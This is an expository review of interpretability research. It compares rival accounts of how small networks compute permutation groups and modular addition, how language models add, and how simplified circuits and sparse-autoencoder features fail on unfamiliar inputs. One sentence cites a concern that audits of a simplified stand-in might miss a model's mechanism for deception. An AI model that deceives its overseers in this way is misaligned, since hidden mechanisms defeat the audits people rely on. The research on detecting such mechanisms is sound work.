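Méloux and colleagues used a program to generate their thousands of rival explanations. Rival explanations have also come from different research teams that studied the same kind of network and each published a tidy account of how it works. Most of these disputes concern small mathematical tasks, where anyone can check the network's answer to every possible input. Later papers claimed to unite the rival accounts, so the disputes also test whether an explanation that covers more cases is more likely to be right.

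### Combining shuffles

The longest dispute is about permutations, which are rearrangements of a fixed number of things, such as cards in a row. If four cards are in the order 1 2 3 4, swapping the first and third gives 3 2 1 4, and then reversing the row gives 4 1 2 3. A single permutation, moving the last card to the front, has the same effect as these two steps. The order of the steps matters, because reversing the row before making the swap gives 2 3 4 1.

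A group is a set of operations in which doing any two in succession has the same effect as doing a single operation in the set, every operation can be undone by one in the set, and one operation changes nothing. The 120 possible shuffles of five cards form a group called $S_5$. The networks receive the labels of two shuffles and have to output the label of the shuffle that combines them, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

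Each network has one hidden layer, usually with 128 neurons. Each neuron adds two numbers, one that depends on each shuffle, and replaces a negative total with zero. The result raises or lowers the scores of the 120 possible answers.

### The matrix account

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that these networks multiply matrices. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and mathematicians can assign one to each shuffle so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to performing one shuffle after another. Such an assignment is called a representation. In the proposed algorithm, the network looks up the matrices for its inputs $a$ and $b$, multiplies them, and gives each possible answer $c$ the score

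$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big),$$

where $\rho(a)$ is the matrix for $a$, $c^{-1}$ is the shuffle that undoes $c$, and $\mathrm{tr}$ adds up the numbers on the diagonal.

The most obvious matrices contain only zeros and ones, and with them the score is the number of cards that $c$ puts in the right place. If the correct result is 4 1 2 3, the answer 4 1 2 3 scores 4 and the answer 4 1 3 2 scores 2. The networks use smaller building blocks called irreducible representations. One of these, the sign representation, assigns 1 to a shuffle that amounts to an even number of swaps and −1 to a shuffle that amounts to an odd number. The standard representation of $S_5$ uses 4×4 matrices, and its score is the number of correctly placed cards minus one.

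Chughtai and colleagues supported the account with evidence from one network. The scores predicted by the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's output scores. The weights that read the inputs consisted almost entirely of entries from those two sets of matrices. They could also recover the product matrices from the neurons' activity almost without error. When they deleted the part of that activity that corresponded to the standard product, the network's loss, the measure of error that training minimises, rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55. Deleting the parts that corresponded to $a$ or $b$ alone did not change the loss.

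These results show that the product is present in the neurons and that the output depends on it, but not how neurons that only add numbers and set negative results to zero could multiply two matrices. Chughtai and colleagues worked this out for the sign representation, where each matrix is a single number, but not for larger matrices.

They also replaced the neurons' activity with exact matrix entries, which reduced the loss by 70%. They took this as confirmation. The result does show that the proposed method solves the task, but a perfectly faithful replacement would have left the loss unchanged. The lower loss means the proposed method combines shuffles slightly better than the network does.

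### The coset account

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained 128 networks in the same set-up and came to a different conclusion. They noticed that most neurons respond to a shuffle with one of only a few values. The shuffles that produce the same value form a coset, a set built from a smaller group inside the larger one. For example, the shuffles that leave the last card in place form a smaller group. Following each of them with a swap of the first and last cards gives a coset, the set of all shuffles that move the last card to the front.

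One of their examples is a neuron that helps determine whether the first card ends up in fifth place. The five places have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The first shuffle contributes minus the value of the place where it puts the card, and the second contributes the value of the place from which it fills fifth place. If the first shuffle puts the card in place 2 and the second moves it from there to place 5, the contributions are −2 and 2, which cancel out. If the second shuffle fills fifth place from place 1 instead, the total is 2 and the neuron becomes active.

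If the neuron is active, the first card is therefore not in fifth place, and the neuron makes the answers that put it elsewhere more likely. An inactive neuron leaves open whether the card is there. For example, when the next shuffle fills fifth place from place 4, the total is −4, which the network turns into zero even though the card is not in fifth place. Another neuron with the signs reversed can cover that case. There are 25 combinations of card and place, which together identify the shuffle.

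To test the account, Stander and colleagues compared every neuron with each of the 156 smaller groups inside $S_5$. More than 99.2% of the neurons in their networks varied less within the cosets of some such group than they did overall, and for most the variation within cosets was close to zero. Removing the neurons that failed this test did not change accuracy in 126 of the 128 networks. In the other two, accuracy fell to 98% and 99%.

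They found no evidence of matrix multiplication except for the sign representation. They also argued that the output scores can't be used to tell which account is right, because a network that counts shared cosets would produce similar scores. In the example above, 4 1 2 3 and 4 1 3 2 both have card 4 in first place and card 1 in second, so counting the shared combinations of card and place gives two, the same as the matrix score. Inside the network, neurons that used the same coset had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 81.4%. Neurons that used different but closely related groups, which often share a representation, had a correlation of about zero.

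### Combining the two accounts

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found both teams' patterns in all the networks they examined. Each neuron's weights fitted a single representation and were nearly constant on cosets. But neither pattern determines how the neurons work together. For example, many sets of values would cancel when the coset account requires it, but some of them would also nearly cancel when they shouldn't. The coset account also omitted the bias, a fixed number added to each answer's score, even though the bias was large in practice.

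The new account is easiest to picture with four cards. The representation matches each shuffle of the cards to a rotation or reflection that moves the corners of a tetrahedron onto one another. A coset consists of the shuffles that move a given corner to the same place. For five cards, the corresponding shape has five evenly spaced corners in four dimensions.

Wu and colleagues propose that the network has a neuron for every ordered pair of corners $b$ and $b'$ (or several that together do the same job). Each neuron measures how far the two shuffles move its corners along a fixed direction $a$, which all the neurons share. Because shuffles only exchange corners, the total score for answer $z$ on inputs $x$ and $y$ simplifies to

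$$f(z\mid x,y)=-\sum_{b,b'} b^{\top}\rho(x^{-1}zy^{-1})\,b'\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big[a^{\top}(b-b')\big],$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero.

If $z$ is the right answer, $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$ is the shuffle that changes nothing, so its matrix leaves every corner in place. For five corners at distance 1 from the centre, the product $b^{\top}b'$ is 1 if the corners are the same and −1/4 if they differ. Pairs of identical corners have no activity, so every active pair adds a quarter of its activity to the right answer's score. For a wrong answer, the matrix moves some corners onto others, and some active pairs subtract their full activity from its score. The right answer therefore scores highest, by the same margin for every input. This explains how the neurons compute the answer, which the matrix account left unexplained.

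### Interventions that could not separate the accounts

Stander and colleagues had also altered their networks in several ways and used the coset account to correctly predict the effects. For example, a neuron that only signals whether its total is zero should still work if the network removes the minus sign from negative totals instead of setting them to zero.

Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on networks trained on addition modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group of integers modulo 53 has no subgroups except itself and the trivial group, so the coset account can't apply.

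| Intervention | Accuracy on shuffles (Stander and colleagues) | Accuracy on addition (Wu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the weights for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Ignore minus signs | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise centred on 1 | 88% | 49.80% |

Each intervention had an effect in the same direction in both kinds of network. The results from the shuffle networks therefore gave little support to the coset account in particular, even though all the predictions held. A failed prediction can rule out an explanation, but a successful one is informative only if rival explanations predict something else.

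### Guarantees for a hundred networks

To test the accounts more strictly, Wu and colleagues turned them into compact proofs, the guarantees of accuracy described in the previous section. They trained 100 networks on $S_5$. For each one, they built an idealised network that follows the new account exactly and calculated the right answer's lead over the next-highest score. This lead is the same for every input, so a single run is enough to find it. They then calculated how far the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. The guarantee covers every input for which that difference is too small to change the answer.

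The method guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. It took 0.75 seconds on average, about a third of the 2.20 seconds needed to run every input. The gap should widen for larger groups, because the method's time grows with the square of the group's size, while the time to run every input grows with the cube. The 0.75 seconds does not include working out which corners each neuron uses. Wu and colleagues ran that step several times per network and kept the version that gave the best guarantee.

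They obtained no useful guarantee from the earlier accounts. The coset account gave a lower bound of 0% on accuracy for every network, because the real scores could differ from the idealised ones by more than the right answer's lead.

The count of 45 networks to none makes the evidence against the coset account look stronger than it is. As with the Max-of-4 proofs, a poor guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been more pessimistic than necessary. They wrote no separate proof for the matrix account, which doesn't specify what the neurons do.

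### Networks that the new account does not fit

The guarantees were close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the rest. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that the new account did not describe 45 of the 100 networks (a separate figure from the 45% with strong guarantees). The 55 networks it did describe had an average guarantee of 91.7%, and at least ten of them must have had guarantees below 95%.

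In some of the other networks, the direction $a$ varied from neuron to neuron, so the simplified formula does not hold. These networks had higher loss and larger weights than the rest, and Wu and colleagues suggest that their training had converged to a poor solution. Others lacked neurons for some pairs of corners. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum by numerical integration, as described earlier for modular addition, but did not confirm this.

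The account fits other groups less well. It failed to describe 48% of the networks trained on shuffles of four cards and 78% of those trained on $A_5$, the group of even shuffles of five cards. Missing pairs were more common in groups whose shapes have many corners relative to the group's size.

These failures count in favour of the test. All 100 networks showed the patterns that the earlier teams had reported, so checking only those patterns would have given no reason to suspect that about half the networks worked differently. Wu and colleagues say they discovered the gaps when they tried and failed to prove a guarantee.

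### Whether separately trained networks agree

Chughtai and colleagues chose this task to test the universality hypothesis. They distinguish a strong form, in which similar training produces the same features and circuits every time, from a weak form, in which networks follow common principles but implement them somewhat arbitrarily. They examined networks of two designs trained on seven groups and concluded that every network used the matrix algorithm. They regard this as evidence for the weak form.

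The strong form failed because networks that differed only in their random starting point learned different representations. Among 50 networks trained on $S_5$, some used two representations and others used more. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to prefer simpler representations, meaning those with smaller matrices. But networks often learned representations with five-row matrices when four rows would have been enough. They also learned the standard representation much more often than another one of the same size.

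Wu and colleagues found that the number of corners in a representation's shape explains the preference better. The standard representation's shape has 5 corners, so a complete circuit needs $5^2=25$ neurons. The smallest suitable shape for the other four-row representation has 10 corners, so its circuit needs 100. They report that ranking all the representations by number of corners gives the same order as ranking them by how often networks learned them. The match in the middle of that ranking is weak evidence, since Chughtai and colleagues describe three of the representations as about equally common.

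Networks may therefore prefer simple solutions after all, but by a measure that researchers identified only once they understood the mechanism. Matrix size would not have predicted a preference between the two four-row representations, because it is the same for both.

### Clocks and pizzas

A similar dispute arose over modular addition, in which a network adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number $n$. Adding hours on a clock face is the case $n=12$. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a transformer trained on modular addition placed each number at an angle on a circle, and they concluded that it added the angles. On a clock face, 2 o'clock is at 60° and 4 o'clock is at 120°, and their sum, 180°, is the angle of 6 o'clock. This method became known as the clock algorithm. A network uses several circles at once, each with its own frequency, which is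 the number of times the angle goes around the circle as the input runs from 0 to $n$.

Ziqian Zhong and colleagues then reported a different method in *The Clock and the Pizza*, also from 2023. In the pizza algorithm, the network adds the positions of the two points instead of their angles. With $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ as the angles, the results are

$$\text{clock: } \big(\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b),\ \sin(\theta_a+\theta_b)\big),\qquad \text{pizza: } \big(\cos\theta_a+\cos\theta_b,\ \sin\theta_a+\sin\theta_b\big).$$

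The pizza result points halfway between the inputs and gets shorter as the inputs get further apart. On the clock face, the pairs 2 and 4, 1 and 5, and 0 and 6 all add up to 6. For 2 and 4, the result points to 3 with length 1.73. For 1 and 5, it also points to 3, but with length 1. The positions of 0 and 6 cancel, so the network needs circles of other frequencies to get the answer.

Zhong and colleagues could change which algorithm appeared by changing how the network's attention worked. They reported the pizza algorithm when attention was fixed to treat all positions alike, and the clock algorithm when the network could adjust its attention in training. Some networks seemed to contain both. This looked like a counterexample to universality, because small changes in design seemed to produce different algorithms for the same simple task.

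### One remainder algorithm for every network

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) claim in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clocks, pizzas and the methods of simpler networks are all versions of one algorithm. They base this algorithm on the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, a number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 must be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be one of 10, 23, 36 and so on. The number is therefore 10, the only one on both lists.

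McCracken and colleagues found that the response of most first-layer neurons varies with each input as a wave of a single frequency. If $n$ is 66 and the frequency is 11, the wave repeats exactly every 6 numbers, so the neuron responds identically to 0, 6, 12 and so on, which form a coset. If $n$ is 67, the same wave repeats about every 6.09 numbers, so the neuron's responses to 0, 6 and 12 are similar but gradually diverge. McCracken and colleagues call such a set of numbers an approximate coset. In their algorithm, each frequency narrows the answer to an approximate coset, and several frequencies together narrow it to one number.

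The account predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs will grow only with the logarithm of $n$. By its formula, five randomly chosen frequencies are enough for $n=59$ to give a 90% chance that the right answer's score leads every other by more than a tenth of the maximum score. For $n=3{,}481$, which is 59 squared, eight are enough. The number of frequencies in trained networks did grow roughly logarithmically. When $n$ was 66, the networks also tended to use frequencies that give exact cosets. In a wide range of networks with one to four layers, replacing the neurons' activity with fitted waves did not reduce accuracy.

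Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable step for encoding the inputs are an exception. They learned about $n/2$ frequencies, or 29 for $n=59$. McCracken and colleagues found that adding a layer or a trainable encoding reduces this to a handful, but they don't know why. Transformers are another exception, because their later layers also contained waves that depend on the sum $a+b$. Simpler networks could be described without these waves.

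### The shape of the representations

*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, December 2025), a follow-up led by two of the same researchers, tests the difference between clocks and pizzas more directly. The team grouped the first-layer neurons by frequency and looked at the shape of each group's activity across all input pairs, just before the network removes negative values. The clock algorithm should produce a circle there, and the pizza algorithm a filled disc.

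They proved that if each neuron adds a wave in $a$ to a wave in $b$ and training treats the two inputs alike, a clock can't occur and only two shapes are possible. If both waves always have the same offset, the shape is the pizza's disc. Otherwise it is a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, which keeps the positions of both inputs separate.

In trained networks, both kinds of attention produced discs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found a disc in a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a clock, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation. Its activity was strongest when the inputs were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as the distinguishing feature of a pizza. Across hundreds of networks, the two attention designs had nearly the same distribution of offsets, although the small difference was statistically significant.

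A simpler network that received the two encoded inputs side by side, instead of added together, formed a torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count this as evidence for universality, because flattening a torus in a particular way produces a disc. They conclude that all the networks use the same class of shapes.

### Unity in the networks and unity in the description

The disc is a real feature of the supposed clock network. Researchers had put two networks in different categories, but a closer look showed the same structure in both. The clock formula requires multiplying waves in $a$ by waves in $b$, and the network had not yet done this in the layer they examined. The test would have detected the multiplication if it had happened there.

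The claim that discs and tori belong to one class is much weaker. A torus here is the list $(\cos\theta_a,\sin\theta_a,\cos\theta_b,\sin\theta_b)$, which contains both inputs before any computation combines them. Every neuron that adds a wave in $a$ to a wave in $b$ is, by a standard identity, a weighted sum of those four numbers. Grouping discs and tori into one class therefore adds nothing to the earlier finding that the neurons add waves.

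The approximate remainder algorithm has a similar weakness. McCracken and colleagues prove that first-layer neurons activate on approximate cosets, but they acknowledge in an appendix that any wave-shaped neuron satisfies the theorem and that their definition makes the proof simple. They had expected networks to use the exact Chinese remainder theorem, but they found no meaningful difference between neurons whose frequencies gave exact cosets and those whose frequencies did not, so they widened the definition to cover both.

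They describe the resulting unity as more abstract than the kind earlier researchers had looked for, and place it at what David Marr called the computational level, which concerns what problem a system solves rather than how. Any two networks that add correctly solve the same problem, so a claim of universality at this level needs further content to be informative. The claim that frequencies grow logarithmically provides some, since it could have turned out false.

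Wu and colleagues united the earlier accounts of shuffling by requiring each neuron both to fit a single representation and to be constant on cosets, which is stricter than what either earlier account required. They also added rules about how the neurons combine. They made more claims about each network, so their account fits fewer networks. McCracken and colleagues took the opposite approach, claiming less about each network so that their account covered every one.

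### Addition in language models

Large language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, and researchers disagree about whether they use one method or many. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues argue that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics". The researchers traced arithmetic to a small set of neurons. Each neuron responds to a simple pattern, such as one of the numbers being in a certain range, and makes answers that fit the pattern more likely. They report that these heuristics together explain most of the models' accuracy on arithmetic prompts.

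In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that three medium-sized models all represent a number as a point on a generalised helix, which combines a steady increase with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They propose that the models add two numbers with a version of the clock algorithm, which turns the helix positions of $a$ and $b$ into the position of $a+b$. They supported this by replacing activity in the models with values calculated from the helix and checking whether the models still favoured the right answer.

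The two papers use different measures of how much behaviour to attribute to their mechanisms, so their results can't be compared directly. Nikankin and colleagues measured how accuracy depends on neurons they had sorted by heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark measured how much of the preference for the right answer their replacements restore. Both papers examine the language model GPT-J, so differences between models are unlikely to explain the whole disagreement.

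The two accounts may overlap. A neuron that promotes answers ending in 5 follows a heuristic, but its response also repeats every 10 numbers, which is one of the helix's circles, so both papers could count it as support. They differ over whether such neurons are separate rules or parts of one calculation. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that they don't know exactly how the models turn the positions of the inputs into the position of the sum. The matrix account of shuffling had the same gap, and filling it changed the explanation.

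*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, March 2025) later found that when Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, using features that act like a memorised table of digit pairs. Combining the two results gives 95. This method is less uniform than a single trigonometric algorithm but more organised than an unordered collection of rules. The study used a different model and method, so it doesn't settle the dispute about GPT-J.

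### How far uniformity can guide researchers

In the work on shuffles, some observations held for every network, but the explanations built on them were incomplete. For example, almost every neuron was constant on cosets, but cosets alone did not explain how any network got its answers. Finding a pattern in many networks is good evidence that the pattern is real, but much weaker evidence that it is the mechanism.

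A uniform explanation can also be true of many networks and still be a poor predictor of how another one works. Someone who worked out the mechanism in one of the 55 well-behaved $S_5$ networks and assumed that another from the same batch used it too would be wrong almost half the time. These networks all had the same design and learned the same task from the same kind of data. When researchers apply an explanation of one language model to another, the two models usually differ more than these networks did.

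Wu and colleagues show a practical way to use a uniform account despite this. They automated the steps for fitting their account to a network, then used a proof to check, separately for each network, whether the fit was good enough to guarantee the network's accuracy. This let them use the account to decide what to look for without having to assume that they would find it.

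## Simplified models tested on unfamiliar inputs

Wu and colleagues could check their account of each shuffle network against all 14,400 possible inputs. For a network that reads text or computer code, researchers can try only a sample, usually drawn from the same kind of data they used to build the explanation. An explanation that fits that sample may still fail on other kinds of data. To test for this, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, simplified part of a network, ran the simplified version in place of the original, and compared the two on familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

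### A simplified attention head

In Friedman and colleagues' main task, a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer completed strings of nested brackets. After "( [ ]", for example, the only closing bracket that fits is ")". The 200,000 training strings used 20 types of bracket and went at most ten levels deep. The researchers scored the network only on closing brackets at least ten positions away from their opening brackets.

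Some test strings had the same arrangement of opening and closing brackets as a training string, but with different bracket types. Others had a new arrangement, and a third set was nested up to 20 levels deep. The network was perfect on familiar arrangements, nearly perfect on new ones, and about 75% accurate on the deeper strings.

The first layer appears to calculate how deeply nested each position is. The head in the second layer uses this depth to find the most recent bracket that is still open. Each position has a query and a key, each a list of 32 numbers, and the head attends most to the positions whose keys best match the current position's query.

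Friedman and colleagues simplified these lists in two ways, using the keys and queries from 1,000 training strings. In dimensionality reduction, they kept only the directions in which the lists vary most, so that four numbers, for instance, could replace 32. In clustering, they sorted the lists into groups and replaced each list with the average of the nearest group. Both methods make the head easier to interpret, because a researcher can plot a few numbers or look through a few groups. The team then calculated the head's attention from the simplified lists, left the rest of the network unchanged, and recorded how often the simplified and original networks predicted the same bracket.

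### Failing where the network succeeds

A simplified version of the network with four directions reached nearly 100% agreement with the original on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements, it departed considerably from the original, which handled them almost perfectly. Simplifying by clustering produced the same pattern. The familiar strings were all short, but one set of new arrangements was limited to similar lengths, so length alone doesn't explain the gap. A version with eight directions did poorly on some deeper strings, at depths 11 and 12, that the original got right.

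The errors suggest that the simplification lost detail about depth that the head needed. Whether the depth is odd or even is one of the most prominent features in the keys and queries. The simplified versions kept this feature but blurred finer differences, such as the one between depths 4 and 6, so the head tended to pick a bracket an even number of positions away from the right one. Dimensionality reduction keeps the features that vary most in the sample, but the network may need one that varies little in order to handle harder inputs.

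Neuroscientists have had a similar problem. For a long time, they studied the retina with simple bars and grids, and they only found neurons that respond when an object moves differently from its background once they used more natural images.

The theoretical argument that simple explanations may predict new data better depends on how the new data differ. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) proves that a rule based on a few features carries over to new data if the features that the rule and the truth depend on are distributed as before, even if everything else changes. The guarantee doesn't apply to the deeper strings, because depth itself has changed.

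Friedman and colleagues also studied a more practical task, predicting the next character in Java functions. They trained networks with four layers of four heads, then simplified one head at a time. On characters that the original network predicted correctly, the simplified networks agreed with it more often in new Java functions than in JavaScript, PHP or Go functions. This difference was larger for closing brackets and for words that had appeared earlier in the function. It was smaller for spaces and Java's reserved words, which a network can often predict from nearby text.

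The most extreme case was a head that appears to be an induction head, which continues repeated patterns. Keeping only 16 of its 64 directions reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the unfamiliar languages. Someone who trusted the simplified version would therefore underestimate how well the network copies words in a language it wasn't trained on.

### Succeeding where the network fails

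A third simplification led to the opposite mistake. The second-layer head in the bracket network usually gives almost all its attention to one bracket, so Friedman and colleagues gave that bracket all of it. This version was faithful on familiar and new arrangements. It was less faithful on the deeper strings, where it was slightly more accurate than the original.

The improvement came particularly when the original already attended most to the correct bracket. Suppose the head gives 40% of its attention to the correct bracket, a "(", and 30% to each of two "[" brackets. The network may predict "]" because the two "[" brackets together get more attention. If all the attention goes to the "(", it predicts ")".

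| Test strings | Accuracy of the network | Simplified keys and queries | All attention on one bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar arrangements | 100% | Nearly 100% agreement with four directions | Faithful |
| New arrangements | Almost 100% | Clearly less faithful | Faithful |
| Greater depth | About 75% | Less faithful, misses some cases the network gets right | Less faithful, slightly more accurate |

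The more accurate version is a worse explanation of the network because it gives right answers where the network gives wrong ones. A researcher who relied on it would slightly overestimate how well the network handles deeply nested brackets. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, raises a related concern that researchers auditing a simplified stand-in for a model could find no mechanism for deception even though the model has one.

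This case also shows that passing one test on unfamiliar inputs does not guarantee passing another. Since this simplification used no data, an unrepresentative sample can't explain every such gap.

### Whether the gap grows with simplification

With all 32 directions, the simplified bracket network is identical to the original, so the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is zero. The gap must appear at some point as directions are removed, but it can't keep growing, because a severe enough simplification also fails on familiar inputs. Friedman and colleagues present most of their agreement rates as graphs and don't claim that the gap grows steadily. In the code task, the average gap was statistically significant at every level of simplification they tested ($p\le 0.005$), although each test compared only three networks. With fewer directions, the gap appeared more consistently across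 types of character.

Researchers often choose the smallest simplification that still agrees with the network on the available data. For the bracket network, a researcher using this method could have chosen four directions, which looked nearly perfect on familiar arrangements but did much worse on new ones.

Some changes in the input produced no gap. Agreement in the code task was no lower on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because other clues in human-written code indicate which bracket comes next. In another task, networks turned instructions such as "turn thrice" into a series of commands. There was no visible gap when the instructions used a familiar verb in new combinations, and a small one when they were longer than those in training.

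We can't tell from these results how large the gap would be in a large language model, because the networks were small and Friedman and colleagues simplified one part at a time. They suggest that simplifying a whole circuit at once might have larger effects. But a large model may often have several clues to the same answer, as in the code task, in which case errors in one head would matter less. It is also harder to find inputs that are truly unfamiliar to a model trained on much of the internet.

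### Circuits tested on altered prompts

More recent work has tested circuits in somewhat larger models, with up to 8 billion weights. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, compared circuits for different versions of the same task. In one task, the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Other versions add a third person or replace the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". Each circuit contained 5% of the connections in GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B.

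Rai and colleagues scored a circuit by how much of the model's preference for the right answer it reproduces, with 1 for the full model and 0 for a model with the whole circuit disabled. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit scored lower on the new version than that version's own circuit did, by more than chance variation in the test prompts would explain. Of 136 pairs of versions, circuits transferred in both directions for 43, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7.

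In another task, the model reads a list of boxes and the object in each, then has to name the object in one box. On questions about the eighth box, Qwen's circuit for that position scored 0.93, while its circuit for the first position scored 0.27. By contrast, circuits for continuing a repeated sequence transferred in all nine pairs. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found in 2024 that circuits generalise poorly to adversarial examples, inputs chosen to make them fail.

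The count of 43 may make the circuits look better than they are, because only a low score counted as a failure. Qwen's circuit for lists of eight boxes scored 1.98 on lists of two, so its preference for the right answer, measured relative to the disabled model, was almost twice as strong as the full model's. This counted as a successful transfer, although it is the same kind of mismatch as the overly accurate bracket network's.

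Rai and colleagues also varied the size of the circuits and found that smaller ones did not consistently transfer worse. On the task with names, small circuits scored much lower on some versions than on the original, but about as well or better on others. The kind of change that lowered scores most also differed between models.

The data used to find a circuit made a clearer difference. Friedman and colleagues had suggested that fitting a simplification to more varied data might narrow the gap, and Rai and colleagues tried something similar, mixing prompts from two tasks. In Llama, a circuit found using addition prompts alone scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on boxes. A circuit of the same size found using an equal mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. With the main search method, circuits found using mixtures worked reasonably well on both tasks in all ten combinations tested,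 though a cruder method produced two exceptions.

However, 98% of the connections in that mixed circuit also appeared in at least one of the two single-task circuits, and most appeared in only one. The mixed circuit covers more inputs because it contains parts of two mechanisms. Broad coverage is therefore weak evidence that an explanation describes one general mechanism.

### Smaller circuits that outperform the network

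*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable results for small circuits. Its approach works with any method that finds a circuit from a set of examples, such as photographs of crocodiles. To leave out components whose selection depends on the particular examples, the researchers rerun the method 1,000 times, each time deleting a random part of the set. In their main tests on images, they keep only components that the method selects in more than about 95% of runs. With 99.9% confidence, each of these components would still be in the circuit if someone added, removed or replaced one example.

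Researchers found circuits in an image classifier using ordinary ImageNet photographs, then tested the circuits on other image collections. The table gives the best accuracy at any circuit size and, in brackets, the share of the network's components in that circuit.

| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (familiar) | 78% | 83% (70%) | 95% (34%) |
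| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% (40%) | 94% (34%) |
| OOD-CV | 20% | 73% (40%) | 93% (27%) |
| ImageNet-C | 57% | 72% (70%) | 92% (42%) |
| ImageNet-O | 81% | 93% (70%) | 98% (42%) |

The certified circuits were smaller and more accurate on every collection, but accuracy does not measure faithfulness. On ImageNet-A, the network is right on only 7% of images and the certified circuits are right on 94%. Both can be right on at most 7% of images and both wrong on at most 6%, so they give the same answer on at most 13%. The same calculation for the ordinary circuits gives a maximum of 47%. A circuit that included every component would match the network on every image but be only 7% accurate.

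The accuracy figures also have a weakness, because Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of the one kind of object it is for. A circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. Some of the improvement may therefore come from removing the parts of the network that support other answers, which would make the circuit worse at telling objects apart.

One of their tests on GPT-2 Small gives better evidence for small circuits. The model has to complete a phrase with a later year than the one it has read. On altered prompts, the full model, the certified circuit and the ordinary circuit were right every time, although the certified circuit used only 0.8% of the connections and the ordinary one 4%. The smaller circuit was no worse on these prompts, at least at giving an acceptable answer. A circuit's score on the usual tests is not a reliable guide to its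 agreement with the full model on new inputs, since *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found that those scores sometimes favour the circuit that behaves worse on held-out prompts.

### Sparse autoencoder features on shifted data

Sparse autoencoders offer an even simpler kind of explanation, in which each feature stands for one concept. Researchers can test whether these features still work on new data by using them to classify texts and comparing the results with those of an ordinary probe, a simple classifier trained on a layer's original activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) made this comparison on eight datasets with changes such as a different language or altered names. Classifiers built from the features of one sparse autoencoder often generalised worse than the ordinary probes.

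*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for sparse autoencoder features that indicate whether a question can be answered from a given text. On familiar data, the best features were about 80% accurate, while probes were about 90% accurate. On other datasets, the features' performance varied greatly, and only a few matched the probes. In image models, however, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that classifiers based on sparse features generalised better than those based on the original activations.

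All three studies measured accuracy against the correct labels. If a feature stops tracking a concept on new data, the explanation that identified it with that concept is wrong. But a feature that classifies new data well may still contribute little to the network's own answers.

A toy example in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) suggests that using few features is not always the cause of failure on unfamiliar inputs. The training data paired the first of three concepts with the second, and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. Sparse autoencoders failed to reconstruct the missing pair, even when the researchers gave them the right answers in training. Sparse coding, which also describes each input with a few features but searches for the best ones separately for each input, recovered all three concepts.

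## Explanation size and faithfulness in language models

Rai and colleagues built each of their main circuits from 5% of a model's connections. A different percentage could have produced different results, and nothing in the model determines the right one. Many researchers therefore measure faithfulness at a range of sizes. The resulting curves of faithfulness against size depend heavily on what the researchers count as a part of the model and what they substitute for the parts they leave out.

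### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 Small completes the sentence in which John gives Mary a drink, a task that Rai and colleagues later reused. A simple method would be to find all the names, discard any that appears twice (here, John), and output the one that remains.

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared before. Others use this to steer the "name mover" heads away from John, so that they attend to Mary and copy her name into the output. The circuit also contains heads that the simple method doesn't need. Two of them push against the right answer, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident. Eight backup heads take over the copying if someone disables the name movers.

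A language model gives each possible next word a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. In the full model, the score for "Mary" was on average 3.56 higher than the score for "John", which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely. To test the circuit, the team replaced the activity of all other heads with an average taken over sentences containing three unrelated names. An average over the original sentences would have removed too little, because one name appears twice in all of them and the average would have preserved that information.

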